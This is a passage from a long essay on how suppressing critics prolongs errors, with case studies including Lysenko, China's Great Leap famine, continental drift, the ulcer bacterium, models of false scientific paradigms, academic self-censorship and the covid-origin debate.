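Lysenko's position began to weaken while Stalin was alive. Lysenko's failures had become obvious, and in 1952 Stalin allowed a botanical journal to print an article against one of his theories. After Stalin died in March 1953, Lysenko soon won over the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, by promising bigger harvests, but the censors had relaxed and the journals opened a debate. The discovery of DNA's structure that year made Lysenko's ideas look absurd even to people who weren't biologists.

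In 1955 three biologists wrote to the party leadership demanding an end to Lysenko's domination of Soviet biology, and more than 300 scientists signed the letter. The signers included the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the state could not easily replace. Physicists had kept some independence because the country needed them. A few years earlier, officials had planned a meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and they dropped the idea only because nuclear research was important to the military.

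Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy because of the letter. In 1956 and 1957 physics institutes set up their own genetics laboratories. These laboratories are probably the best examples of what Aaronson calls fortresses of truth, because physicists used their field's protection to shelter genetics, which had none.

But Lysenko stayed on as Khrushchev's personal adviser, and it was still unsafe to criticise him. Although his critics had been right for more than 30 years, genetics regained its place only after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Lysenko retired in 1965, according to *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly*. The critics' persistence mattered most afterwards, because there were still people who could teach genetics. Mikhail Lobashev, whom Leningrad's university had dismissed in 1948, had published a textbook on the subject in 1963.

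Recovery was slow, and lifting the ban did not bring criticism back at full strength, because many of the people who had enforced the error kept their jobs. Lysenko's followers still ran many departments and trained new supporters. The official who had chaired the 1948 meeting was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. Until the mid-1980s, the authorities prosecuted or drove out people who tried to investigate what had happened. In 2014, two Russian books praised Lysenko as a great scientist.

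### China's imaginary grain

In 1957 the Chinese Communist Party invited criticism and then punished nearly half a million people as "rightists". *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) notes that criticising the government's grain purchases was one of the main reasons people were given the label. The next year Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. He made two senior colleagues confess to being too cautious, and several local leaders lost their posts for the same reason.

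Local officials learned what Mao wanted to hear. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how they then competed to report larger harvests. On 8 June 1958, village officials in Henan province reported a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes a hectare, the yield Lysenko had promised Stalin. By September, officials in Guangdong were reporting 450 tonnes of rice a hectare.

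The leaders in Beijing realised that officials were exaggerating. In November the vice-premier in charge of agriculture allowed for this and estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. The real figure was about 200 million. An accurate estimate was nearly impossible because he didn't know how much each province had exaggerated. Shandong had reported about four times its real harvest, while Jilin had added only 13 per cent.

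The error then grew in roughly this order:

1. Officials reported enormous harvests, and the government believed much of what they said.
2. It demanded more grain, moved millions of peasants into industry and, because Mao was worried about a surplus, cut the area sown with grain by about 10 per cent in 1959.
3. The real harvest fell while the state took more of it, so the villages went hungry.
4. Hungry peasants could not work as hard, and the next harvest was smaller still.
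5. Officials who had reported plenty could not admit to a shortage without exposing themselves. They accused peasants of hiding grain, searched their homes and went on reporting high yields.

Suppose a village of 400 people harvests 120 tonnes of grain and the state takes 30 per cent, leaving 210 kilograms for each villager. If officials exaggerate the harvest by 88 per cent, which He and Wu give as the national figure for 1958, and the state takes 30 per cent of the reported amount, each villager keeps 131 kilograms. The official minimum ration for city people who did little physical work was 165 kilograms. If the next harvest is 15 per cent smaller and the officials report the same amount as before, each villager keeps 86 kilograms. The state's actual demands rose less than in this example, but it still took 40 per cent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, from a harvest that was 13 per cent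 smaller.

The table shows what happened nationally, mostly using figures from Fan and colleagues.

| Year | Real harvest | Grain the state took | Foreign trade in grain | Deaths above the normal number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | About 200 million tonnes | More than in 1957 | 2.7 million tonnes of net exports | About 1 million |
| 1959 | Down 15% | Up 10–14.5% | 4.2 million tonnes of net exports | 4.1 million |
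| 1960 | Down another 15–16% | Down slightly, but a larger share of the harvest | 2.7 million tonnes of net exports | 10.1 million |
| 1961 | Beginning to recover | Down again | 4.5 million tonnes of net imports | 2.1 million |

These deaths add up to about 17 million, near the low end of the estimates. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) cites a range of 18.5 to 30 million, He and Wu say more than 30 million, and the encyclopedia article *Great Leap Forward* gives 15 to 55 million.

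Estimates differ on how much of the damage came from this loop. An and colleagues estimated that excessive grain collection, by starving the workforce, caused 52 per cent of the fall in output, while moving labour and other resources into industry caused 29 per cent and bad weather 16 per cent. Li and Yang lowered the combined share of the two policies from about 80 to 61 per cent in the published version, *The Great Leap Forward* (2005). In both versions, policy accounts for most of the collapse, but the exact shares depend on the method.

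### Peng Dehuai's letter

Some leaders discovered the exaggeration early. According to *The Great Famine*, defence minister Peng Dehuai visited Hunan province in spring 1959, found conditions grave and concluded that officials had inflated the harvest figures. When the party's leaders met at Lushan that July, Peng wrote Mao a long letter criticising the rashness of the campaign and the false reports.

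A participant recalled in Time's *No Dissent* that he had expected the Central Committee to moderate its policies at Lushan, but that the opposite happened. Peng and his supporters lost their posts. Bowdoin College's *Crop Procurement* describes the campaign against "right deviation" that followed, in which officials attacked people for telling the truth. The harvest was already falling, but local officials who had seen what happened to Peng kept reporting high yields.

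The crackdowns in Moscow and at Lushan came when critics were gaining ground, unlike in the earlier model of believers as censors. Lysenko sought Stalin's protection when biologists were turning against him, and Mao purged Peng, a senior leader who had finally put the problem in writing. A ruler who treats criticism as a threat may punish it most severely when it is about to succeed.

Peng may even have made things worse, if Mao would otherwise have moderated the campaign, but nobody knows whether he would have. Peng's letter also did not mention famine, so Mao could have accepted all of it without learning that people were starving.

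### Who knew about the famine

Fan and colleagues inferred what officials knew about the famine from what they did with grain. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send away, and provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to hungry villages. In 1959 and 1960, the provinces with the worst famine sold more grain back, so their officials evidently knew about it. But Beijing did not reduce its demands on those provinces until 1961, although it had done so promptly after floods in 1954 and 1956.

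Fan and colleagues conclude that the central government was largely unaware of the famine. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that local officials knew, because leaders who knew about the famine but cared more about industry would also have kept taking grain. Fan and colleagues reply that mass starvation endangered Mao's own position, and that he reversed his policies once he understood its extent. Still, the leaders had some warning and were too easily reassured. Fan and colleagues mention that a few officials reported shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later the officials reported that everything was under control.

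The genuine grain figures survived in the files. The director of the national statistics bureau had advised his provincial colleagues to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the real figures in case Beijing ever asked for them. After the famine, statisticians were able to use these records to recalculate the harvests.

The government began to correct its errors after a disaster too large to hide in Xinyang, a district of Henan, where at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders tried to stop refugees from leaving, and Mao heard about the disaster only in October 1960. He then sent colleagues around the country and even asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful man in the party, spent two months in his home region in early 1961 and discovered how false the reports had been.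 The government imported grain, took less from the villages and sent workers back to the land. Excess deaths fell by almost four fifths in a year.

China's leaders therefore corrected this error without free speech or a change of ruler. It took them about three years, by which time about 15 million people had died, while Lysenko's error lasted for decades. The Chinese correction was probably faster because people could check the facts more easily. A bodyguard could see that his neighbours were starving, but not whether wheat inherits the effects of a cold spell.

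### Fear and ambition

Officials may have exaggerated their harvests because they feared punishment or hoped for promotion. To test the effect of fear, He and Wu counted the people whom the party had purged as rightists in 1,389 counties before the Great Leap Forward. Officials in counties with more victims exaggerated more. An increase from 55 to 226 victims in a county raised the chance that the state would leave villagers with less than 165 kilograms of grain each by 11 percentage points. It also raised the death rate in a famine year from about 26 to 28 per thousand.

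That is a modest effect on deaths. But officials everywhere knew about the purge, and a comparison between counties can't measure a fear that officials in all of them shared. It is also not direct evidence about Lushan, because it concerns the earlier purge.

*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011), the best-known study of officials' ambition, argued that officials took too much grain to improve their chances of promotion. In 2023, the *American Political Science Review* published an *Expression of Concern* warning that the article may contain errors that make its main findings unreliable, and that the original data are no longer available.

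In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) tested the idea differently. Some provincial leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, and others were alternate members, who could still hope to become full ones. Kung compared leaders ranked just above or just below the line between the two groups, since they should have been alike in most other respects. The gap in grain collection between the groups was three times as large near the line as overall. This is better evidence that ambition mattered, although Kung also co-wrote the disputed article.

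If ambition was enough to make officials lie, ending the purges would not have made their reports honest, because an official with nothing to fear would still have wanted to report a better harvest than his rivals.

### Whether a free press would have helped

The economist Amartya Sen thinks newspapers could have saved many of these people. His 1981 book on famine did not discuss democracy, but he took up the subject after learning how many people had died in China. He argues that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort, and that a government facing elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers has to make one. ThePrint explains that he mainly compares China with India, which has had no major famine since it became an independent democracy.

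Newspapers might prevent a famine by telling the government about it or by embarrassing the government into acting. If Fan and colleagues are right that Beijing did not know, accurate news would have helped even a dictator. If Mao knew and didn't care, accurate news would not have been enough without some way to put pressure on him.

The Bengal famine of 1943 suggests that a newspaper can prompt action against a famine even without elections. Britain still ruled India and tightly controlled the press, and even members of the British parliament did not know about the famine. According to the Daily Maverick, people acted only after Ian Stephens, the editor of a Calcutta newspaper, broke ranks and published graphic reports. The response came late, and about 3 million people died.

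Sen's critics think he claims too much for democracy. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, objects that his argument rests partly on assumptions about what motivates people, and challenges it with the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar. *Democracy might not prevent famine after all* (2009) reports a study that used case studies and statistics to question whether democracies are protected from famine. These are good objections to the idea that elections guarantee safety, but they do less to show that censorship was harmless in China, where the official newspapers celebrated record crops.

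A press may not need to be very free to report a famine. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argued that Zimbabwe's newspapers would have reported one despite censorship and physical intimidation, whereas Burma's would not. On this view, a government can restrict much opinion and still learn about its worst mistakes, as long as someone can publish the facts about them. But this works only for facts that a reporter can recognise. Reporters at a free newspaper in Moscow could have photographed a failed crop, but they would have needed a geneticist such as Vavilov to tell them what was wrong with Lysenko's theory.

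### Communities without prisons

A forum or a profession may not behave like these two states, because Stalin and Mao could kill their critics, and each controlled almost every job, publisher and source of official information in his country. The two cases are also among the most notorious in history, so they can show that suppressing critics may prolong an error, but not how often it does.

Even without terror, any leader who relies on subordinates for information and decides their careers may receive flattering reports. Fan and colleagues suggest a comparison with the investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose chief executive dismissed two dissenting risk managers shortly before it went bankrupt in 2008. They think the dismissals may have taught other employees to go along with him.

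But they also cite research showing that many people who worked in mortgage securities during the American housing boom were buying homes for themselves at the peak, which suggests that they believed in the boom. China's local officials knew about the famine and hid it, so a safe way to report it might have brought out the truth. Such protection would have done much less for bankers who had no doubts to report.

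Control of jobs and evidence may therefore be a better guide than the severity of the penalties. A profession with one licensing body, one main journal and a few employers could silence a critic without threatening her with prison. An internet forum usually can't, because someone banned by its moderators keeps her job, her data and her freedom to publish elsewhere. Her position is closer to that of Lysenko's British critics than to Vavilov's.

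## Scientific orthodoxy without a state censor

In most countries today, nobody goes to prison for disputing a scientific theory. But a scientist needs journals to publish her work, funders to pay for it and colleagues to hire her, and the people who make these decisions may already be sure that she is wrong. For about half a century, geologists resisted the idea that continents move, whereas doctors accepted within about ten years that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. Neither case is a very good example of a stubborn profession suppressing the truth, though people often tell both stories that way.

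### Moving continents

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and that their rocks and fossils match. Most geologists rejected the idea, and some ridiculed it.

Wegener's opponents had some good reasons to reject his theory. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents along, but physicists calculated that these forces were far too weak. He thought Greenland was moving by metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres. His opponents could also explain the matching fossils by supposing that animals had crossed land bridges that later sank. Ridicule may have discouraged some supporters, but it didn't keep the theory out of print. Wegener published four editions of his book,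 and geologists debated it at a meeting in New York in 1926.

In the 1950s, physicists who studied the magnetism of ancient rocks found signs that the continents had moved relative to one another. A more decisive test came from the sea floor. The American geologist Harry Hess suggested in the early 1960s that new sea floor forms along mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards on both sides. As molten rock cools, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. If Hess was right, the floor on the two sides of a ridge should carry matching magnetic stripes. For example, if the floor moves 4 centimetres a year in each direction, rock that formed during a reversal 780,000 years ago should now lie about 31 kilometres from the ridge on both sides.

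Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published this prediction in *Nature* in 1963. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had thought of it independently, but two journals rejected his paper, and a reviewer for one of them said it was better suited to a cocktail party. Morley lost much of the credit because of the rejections, but they hardly delayed geology, because Vine and Matthews published the same idea. In 1966 researchers published a survey of the Pacific floor that showed a strikingly symmetrical pattern, and within a few years most geologists had changed their minds.

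### A bacterium in the stomach

According to the usual account, one mistaken study stopped research on ulcer bacteria for 30 years. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. His staining method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria such as *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes most ulcers. Zollman used this story to illustrate the danger that a misleading result poses in his treatment model when it reaches everyone.

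Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann tested the account in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) by analysing English-language ulcer research from the decade before Palmer's study. They concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Doctors had seen bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875, but the first people to blame particular species chose the wrong ones, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Edward Rosenow, for example, thought streptococci spread to the stomach from places such as the teeth and tonsils, and advised surgeons to remove the sources of infection. Meanwhile, surgeons had found they could treat ulcers fairly well by cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid. Radomski and colleagues trace the story about Palmer mainly to Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, the Australian doctors who identified *H. pylori* in the early 1980s.

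The doctors who doubted Warren and Marshall had evidence too. The physician Kimball Atwood points out on the website Science-Based Medicine that acid-reducing drugs healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking them, so something else might have been involved, but it was reasonable to think that acid was the cause.

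Atwood also doubts that anyone could have made the discovery much earlier. Doctors needed flexible endoscopes to take samples safely from living patients, and these became widely available only in the late 1970s. The bacterium grows unusually slowly. Laboratory staff threw away Marshall and Warren's first 34 cultures after two days because nothing had grown. The 35th succeeded because it was left to grow over a five-day Easter holiday.

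Marshall did meet resistance. *Delayed Gratification* reports that the Australian Gastroenterological Society rejected his study in 1982. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia" and "came across as a zealot". But *The Lancet* published the work in 1984, and Peterson later co-wrote a book chapter about the infection with Marshall. The most persuasive evidence came from trials in which ulcers seldom returned after antibiotics cleared the infection. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics, and Warren and Marshall won the Nobel prize in 2005.

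Published research changed more slowly than official advice. A 2026 paper, *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models*, measured how often terms appeared together in scientific abstracts. By that measure, ulcers did not become more closely associated with bacterial infection than with psychological stress until 2001. The measure is a crude guide to opinion because it also counts papers that mention stress to dismiss it.

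The contrast between 50 years and ten depends on when one starts counting. Medicine took more than a century if one starts in 1875, when doctors had already seen bacteria in ulcers, and geology took about five years if one starts in 1963, when Vine and Matthews published their prediction. In both fields, most experts changed their minds within about a decade of somebody finding a test that could clearly separate the rival theories. Most of the delay came before such tests were available, and the rejection of papers explains little of it.

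### Weak tests and loyal judges

The economist Milton Friedman argued that a shortage of experimental evidence slows the rejection of false theories but doesn't prevent it. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, built a model in which this is true only if scientists are unbiased. A paradigm is a theory that guides a community's research. Their model has two, one of which describes the world better, and it works as follows:

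1. Tenured scientists, who have permanent jobs, train students in their own paradigm.
2. A randomly chosen tenured scientist decides whether each student gets tenure too.
3. The better paradigm leads to better research on average, so an unbiased judge would reject fewer of its followers.
4. Actual judges favour candidates who share their paradigm.
5. Successful candidates train and judge the next generation, and the others leave. Nobody ever changes paradigm.

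Let a be the chance that an unbiased judge rejects a follower of the better paradigm, and p the chance that she rejects a follower of the worse one. Akerlof and Michaillat call p the power of the science, by analogy with the power of a statistical test. Let b be the strength of the bias. Judges who follow the worse paradigm multiply both their chance of rejecting an opponent and their chance of accepting an ally by 1 + b. Judges who follow the better paradigm multiply their chance of rejecting an ally and their chance of accepting an opponent by 1 − b.

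The better paradigm is certain to win if

p ≥ a + b/(1 + b)

Below that level of power, the outcome depends on s, the share of tenured scientists who follow the better paradigm at the start. Suppose a is 0.30, p is 0.40 and b is 0.20. Unbiased judges would give tenure to 70 per cent of candidates from the better paradigm and 60 per cent from the worse. But if only a tenth of the judges follow the better paradigm, about 65 per cent of its candidates get tenure, compared with about 70 per cent from the worse. The worse paradigm then keeps growing because its followers do most of the judging, even though they are no more biased than their opponents.

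The table gives the false paradigm's tipping point, as a share of tenured scientists.

| Chance that an unbiased judge rejects a follower of the false paradigm (p) | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| 0.30, the same as for the better paradigm | 50% |
| 0.35 | 63% |
| 0.40 | 78% |
| 0.47 or more | None, because the false paradigm always dies out |

A community that has passed the tipping point can escape only if the tests become more powerful, so that

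p > a + b(1 − 2s) / [1 + b(1 − 2s)]

In the example, where a tenth of the judges follow the better paradigm, power would have to rise from 0.40 to just above 0.44. The increase is small, but nobody inside the false paradigm has much reason to look for it.

Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate this with astronomy. Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun in 1543, but it won few converts for almost a century. It spread quickly after Galileo used new telescopes to observe the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter, which were hard to reconcile with the old theory. The magnetic stripes on the sea floor had a similar effect in geology.

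A profession can also be poor at correcting its errors because it ignores the tests it has. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients whose doctors bled them in the first four days of illness with patients bled later. The death rate was 76 per cent higher among those bled early. Thirty years later, John Hughes Bennett reported no deaths among 105 pneumonia patients he had treated without bleeding in Edinburgh, where more than a third had died when bleeding was standard. Yet a leading medical textbook still recommended some bloodletting for pneumonia in 1942. Physicians trusted their own experience over statistics about other doctors' patients, and a young doctor joined the profession by showing that he could carry out the accepted treatments.

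American surgeons later resisted a test that might have proved them wrong. Since the 1890s many had treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation that removes the breast and the muscle beneath it. In 1961 George Crile published figures that suggested smaller operations saved just as many lives. More than ten years passed before anyone began a large randomised trial, which leading cancer surgeons fiercely opposed. The editor of the American Cancer Society's journal compared such trials to Russian roulette. This objection appealed to the consequences of a trial, but it assumed the standard operation was better, which was what the trial would test. The results, published in 1981, showed that survival was the same with the smaller operations. The surgeons hadn't stopped Crile from publishing, but their opposition to the trial helped delay the evidence that could settle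 the question.

These cases show how the model might apply, but they don't test it, because Akerlof and Michaillat chose examples in which a better theory had struggled. The assumption that scientists never change paradigm is also too strong. Many geologists changed their minds in the 1960s, and so did Walter Peterson. If judges can be persuaded, a false paradigm should be easier to escape than the model implies, though persuading them still takes good evidence.

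### After an eminent scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined a version of this claim in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research.

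For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, a computer program found other papers on the same topic. This produced 3,076 small subfields, with an average of 76 papers each by the time the scientist died. The researchers compared them with 31,142 subfields built around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. They paired papers from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations, and whose eminent scientists were within five years of each other in age.

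The table shows how the number of papers changed after a death, relative to the comparison subfields.

| Papers | Change |
|---|---|
| By the dead scientist's former collaborators | −21% |
| By everyone else | +9% |
| By everyone else, among the most cited 1% of all papers that year | +38% |
| By everyone else, among the least cited quarter | −3%, which could be chance |

The extra papers came mostly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. The papers addressed its main topics but drew on newer ideas from other fields, and they were less likely to cite the dead scientist. The pattern was much the same whether the death was sudden or expected, so the scientists' declining health is unlikely to explain it.

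Direct suppression by the eminent scientists explains very little of this. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a leading figure. In support of this, the rise was about 13 per cent in the subfields of the more highly cited scientists, but about 4 per cent in the others' subfields. The rise also seemed smaller where the scientist's collaborators sat on grant panels or wrote editorials. That evidence is weaker, because those subfields may have differed in other ways.

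If these scientists discouraged outsiders merely by being eminent, a community can lose useful criticism without anyone trying to suppress it. But the study doesn't show that the dead scientists had been protecting errors, and the new papers did not generally overturn what the subfield had believed. The newcomers also wrote fewer papers elsewhere, so their total output did not increase. Azoulay and colleagues say that an established leader may benefit a young field by giving it shared assumptions and methods, and they draw no policy conclusions.

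Planck's remark is also less accurate about major scientific revolutions than people assume. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept such revolutions more slowly than newcomers do.

### Suppression out of concern for others

Scientists may suppress work because they think it will hurt people, not only because they think it is wrong. In their review of censorship by scientists, Clark and colleagues argue that popular accounts focus too much on dogmatic officials, and that the censors are often scientists, who may be protecting their own reputations, a colleague's career or a vulnerable group. For example, a supervisor who tells a student to avoid a controversial topic may want to help her find a job.

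Their figures suggest such pressure is common in the United States. In a national survey of academics at four-year colleges and universities, 34 per cent said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25 per cent said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. Between 4 and 11 per cent said their institutions had disciplined or threatened them over teaching or research. In surveys of American, British and Canadian academics, up to a quarter supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings, as did 43 per cent of PhD students.

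The review also counts 486 scholars whom people tried to punish for their teaching or research between 2000 and June 2023. That is about 21 a year in a country with hundreds of thousands of academics, though each case may frighten many others. In 64 cases, other scholars had attacked a colleague's research, nearly always because they thought it was harmful. The count comes from Lukianoff's group, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, and three of the review's authors worked in its research department.

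A study of ethics boards provides better evidence of a double standard, because it compared proposals that differed only in their subject. The boards rejected proposals to test for discrimination against white men more often than proposals to test for discrimination against women and minorities. They gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but did not apply them consistently. Someone who saw only one rejection letter could not have detected the bias.

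Clark and colleagues acknowledge that most of what they want to know has not yet been measured. They cite some evidence that people overestimate how much harm research will do, and they propose asking scientists to forecast the harm from controversial papers and then checking the forecasts. They disagreed among themselves about when censorship is justified, and they accept that it may sometimes do more good than harm.

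The review drew a published criticism, and the team replied. One team member, al-Gharbi (2023), wrote that the critic had "modeled the very phenomenon the paper highlighted" by justifying censorship on prosocial grounds. That description may be fair, but it does not answer the critic's argument. If every argument for restricting research counts as another example of the problem, no such argument can succeed, however good it is.

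### The paper on female mentors

One of the review's examples is a paper that *Nature Communications* published on 17 November 2020 and retracted five weeks later. The paper claimed that junior women in science do better with male mentors than with female ones. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature Communications retracts much-criticized paper on mentorship* (2020), the paper suggested that policies encouraging women to mentor women might hold back the women they were meant to help. Critics objected almost at once, and within two days the journal said it would investigate.

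The main criticism was sound. AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan (2020) explain in their *Retraction Note* that they counted senior scientists as mentors if those scientists had written papers with a junior colleague in the same discipline and institution, and judged the quality of the mentoring by the senior scientists' citations and connections. Three outside experts agreed with the critics that findings about co-authors don't necessarily apply to mentors. There is also evidence that papers by women attract fewer citations, so a junior scientist who writes with a senior woman might have fewer citations even if the woman is an excellent mentor.

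It is less clear that retraction was the right remedy. Jessica (2021), a researcher, examined the case on a statistics blog in *Authors retract the Nature Communications paper on female mentors*. She found the paper's use of the word "mentorship" very annoying but not fatal, because anyone who read the paper could see what its authors had measured. She would keep retraction for fraud, plagiarism and mistakes that a careful reader couldn't be expected to find, and would have attached a warning to this paper instead. She worries that if journals retract only some of the many papers that overstate their conclusions, political views will influence which ones they choose. One reader disagreed, arguing that the paper misused the word so pervasively that even dedicated readers would slip up.

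The journal said that discomfort with a paper's conclusions would never alone justify a retraction. But in their statement, the authors gave technical reasons and also expressed deep regret for the pain they had caused. They still believed their findings about co-authors. Several people who commented on Jessica's post suspected that an equally weak paper praising female mentors would not have been retracted. Nobody can tell from a single case whether they were right. Clark and colleagues recommend that journals record every serious retraction request so that researchers can look for double standards.

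Open criticism had exposed the error before *Nature Communications* retracted its paper on female mentors. Times Higher Education's *Nature Communications blasted for paper knocking female mentors* (2020) reports that reviewers had pointed out flaws before publication, and readers repeated the objections within days. A prominent warning on the paper would have let readers see the claim and the criticism together. The retraction warned readers more clearly not to rely on the paper, but it cast doubt on the co-authorship findings, which the experts had not shown to be false.

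The policies that followed may have had a greater effect than the retraction. *Nature Communications* promised to pay more attention to potential harm, and *Nature Human Behaviour* later said it might reject or retract articles that could undermine the dignity of human groups. Clark and colleagues object that this lets editors suppress good research because of harms that nobody has specified or measured. Under such a policy, an editor could reject a conclusion no matter how strong the evidence for it.

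### The heretics nobody remembers

People who think a profession is suppressing the truth often point to Galileo, Wegener or Marshall. These cases prove that experts can be wrong and dissenters right. They can't show how often this happens, because people remember the dissenters who were right and forget most of the others. Suppose that 1,000 scientists dispute accepted theories and 20 of them are right. If historians write about ten of those 20 and five of the other 980, their readers will think that two thirds of dissenters are right, when the true figure is 2 per cent.

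The history of ulcers includes both kinds of dissenter. In 1958 John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, decided that ulcers were an infection and began treating them with antibiotics. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper, the Greek authorities refused to approve his pills, and in 1968 his medical association fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, shortly before Warren and Marshall's discovery.

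Atwood thinks Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly, but points out that people can distinguish him from a quack only in hindsight. He compares Lykoudis with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with pancreatic enzymes. Both relied on grateful patients, said their treatment was harmless, got into trouble with the authorities and begged for a proper trial. Gonzalez got one, and patients with pancreatic cancer who chose chemotherapy lived about three times as long as those who chose his treatment.

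Rosenow had also believed that bacteria caused ulcers, and his colleagues were right to reject his theory. If they had ignored the evidence against it, surgeons might have kept removing people's teeth and tonsils needlessly. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, a 2026 article, disputes the bacterial theory that now prevails. If its argument fails, few people are likely to remember that it challenged the orthodoxy.

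The record may also leave out dissenters who were right but whose ideas nobody has yet rediscovered. Lykoudis would still look like a crank if nobody had discovered *H. pylori*. A list of famous cases could therefore make dissent look either more or less reliable than it is.

Dissenters can be worth hearing even if few of them are right, because some claims are easy to test and would be very valuable if true. Lykoudis proposed giving his treatment to 50 patients and the usual one to another 50. If one in 50 such proposals succeeded, finding one good treatment would take about 5,000 patients. That might be worthwhile for a disease as common as ulcers, but nearly half of those patients would receive a new treatment that didn't work, and some of these treatments would be dangerous. Regulators can reasonably ask for some evidence first. They asked Lykoudis to identify the bacterium, a sensible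 request, but he could not have grown it with the methods of the time.

To estimate how often dissenters are right, researchers would have to choose a group of them before knowing the outcome. For example, they could take every paper a journal rejected in one year and check decades later which claims had held up. They could then measure the journal's selectivity by comparing the share of false claims it had rejected with the share of true claims it had rejected. Journals rarely release the records needed for this. Clark and colleagues knew of only one journal, *Meta-Psychology*, that shares its reviews of rejected papers.

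## A suppressed hypothesis that returned: the origin of covid-19

Nobody yet knows for certain how covid-19 began, whereas it is clear that Lysenko was wrong and Marshall was right. Most virologists think the virus passed to people from animals, while some scientists and several governments' analysts suspect it came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Facebook banned one version of the laboratory hypothesis in February 2021 and lifted the ban less than four months later. We can judge whether Facebook was right to treat the question as closed even though we don't know the answer.

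A laboratory origin could mean that researchers caught a natural virus while collecting or handling samples, or that a virus they had altered escaped. People often confuse the two, but the evidence for them differs, and Facebook's rule mentioned only a man-made virus.

### Public certainty and private doubt

The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses, so scientists wondered from the start whether the virus had come from there. Anthony Fauci, who then directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, recorded their early discussions in a diary that Senator Rand Paul released in July 2026. Anderson (2026), in *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19*, describes the main entries. On 31 January 2020, scientists warned Fauci about the virus's furin cleavage site, a feature that helps it infect human cells and that its known close relatives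 lack. They told him that the mutations there "could not have occurred naturally". On a conference call the next day, participants suggested that somebody might have inserted the site deliberately, but Fauci noted that "there was not total agreement". Paul's Senate office, in *Featured Files*, says about half the scientists on the call thought the virus looked "constructed".

The published statements were much firmer. In February, 27 public health scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning conspiracy theories that the virus did not have a natural origin. In March, some of the scientists who had privately considered that the virus might have been engineered published a paper in *Nature Medicine*, usually known as "Proximal Origin". They concluded that the virus was "not a laboratory construct" and said they did not think any laboratory scenario was plausible. Fauci cited the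 paper at the White House on 17 April. According to the Washington Examiner's *Five years ago*, its authors exchanged messages that day indicating that they still thought the virus could have come from a laboratory.

Paul calls this a cover-up, and he can point to an email that Fauci asked the head of the National Institutes of Health to delete after reading on 2 February. Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary'* (2026) reports that many scientists told NPR the diary shows experts changing their minds as they learned more. That reasonably explains the doubts in January and February, which the scientists who wrote the paper could have resolved before publishing it. It explains their April messages less well, because they wrote those a month after the paper appeared.

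Perhaps they thought a laboratory accident was possible but unlikely. Fauci took that view in his diary, where he was "almost certain" that the virus had evolved naturally but kept an open mind about a leak. However, someone who read only the paper would have thought its authors were more certain than they were. They left out their remaining doubts although nobody had censored them, and others then cited the paper as proof that the question was settled.

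Some American officials were less certain in secret. In May 2020 analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, concluded that conditions at the Wuhan institute would have allowed an altered coronavirus to escape by accident. They gave the natural and laboratory theories equal weight, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*. The possibility of an accident is weak evidence that one happened. But the assessment, which the public did not see until June 2026, shows that informed people considered the question open.

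### Fifteen weeks on Facebook

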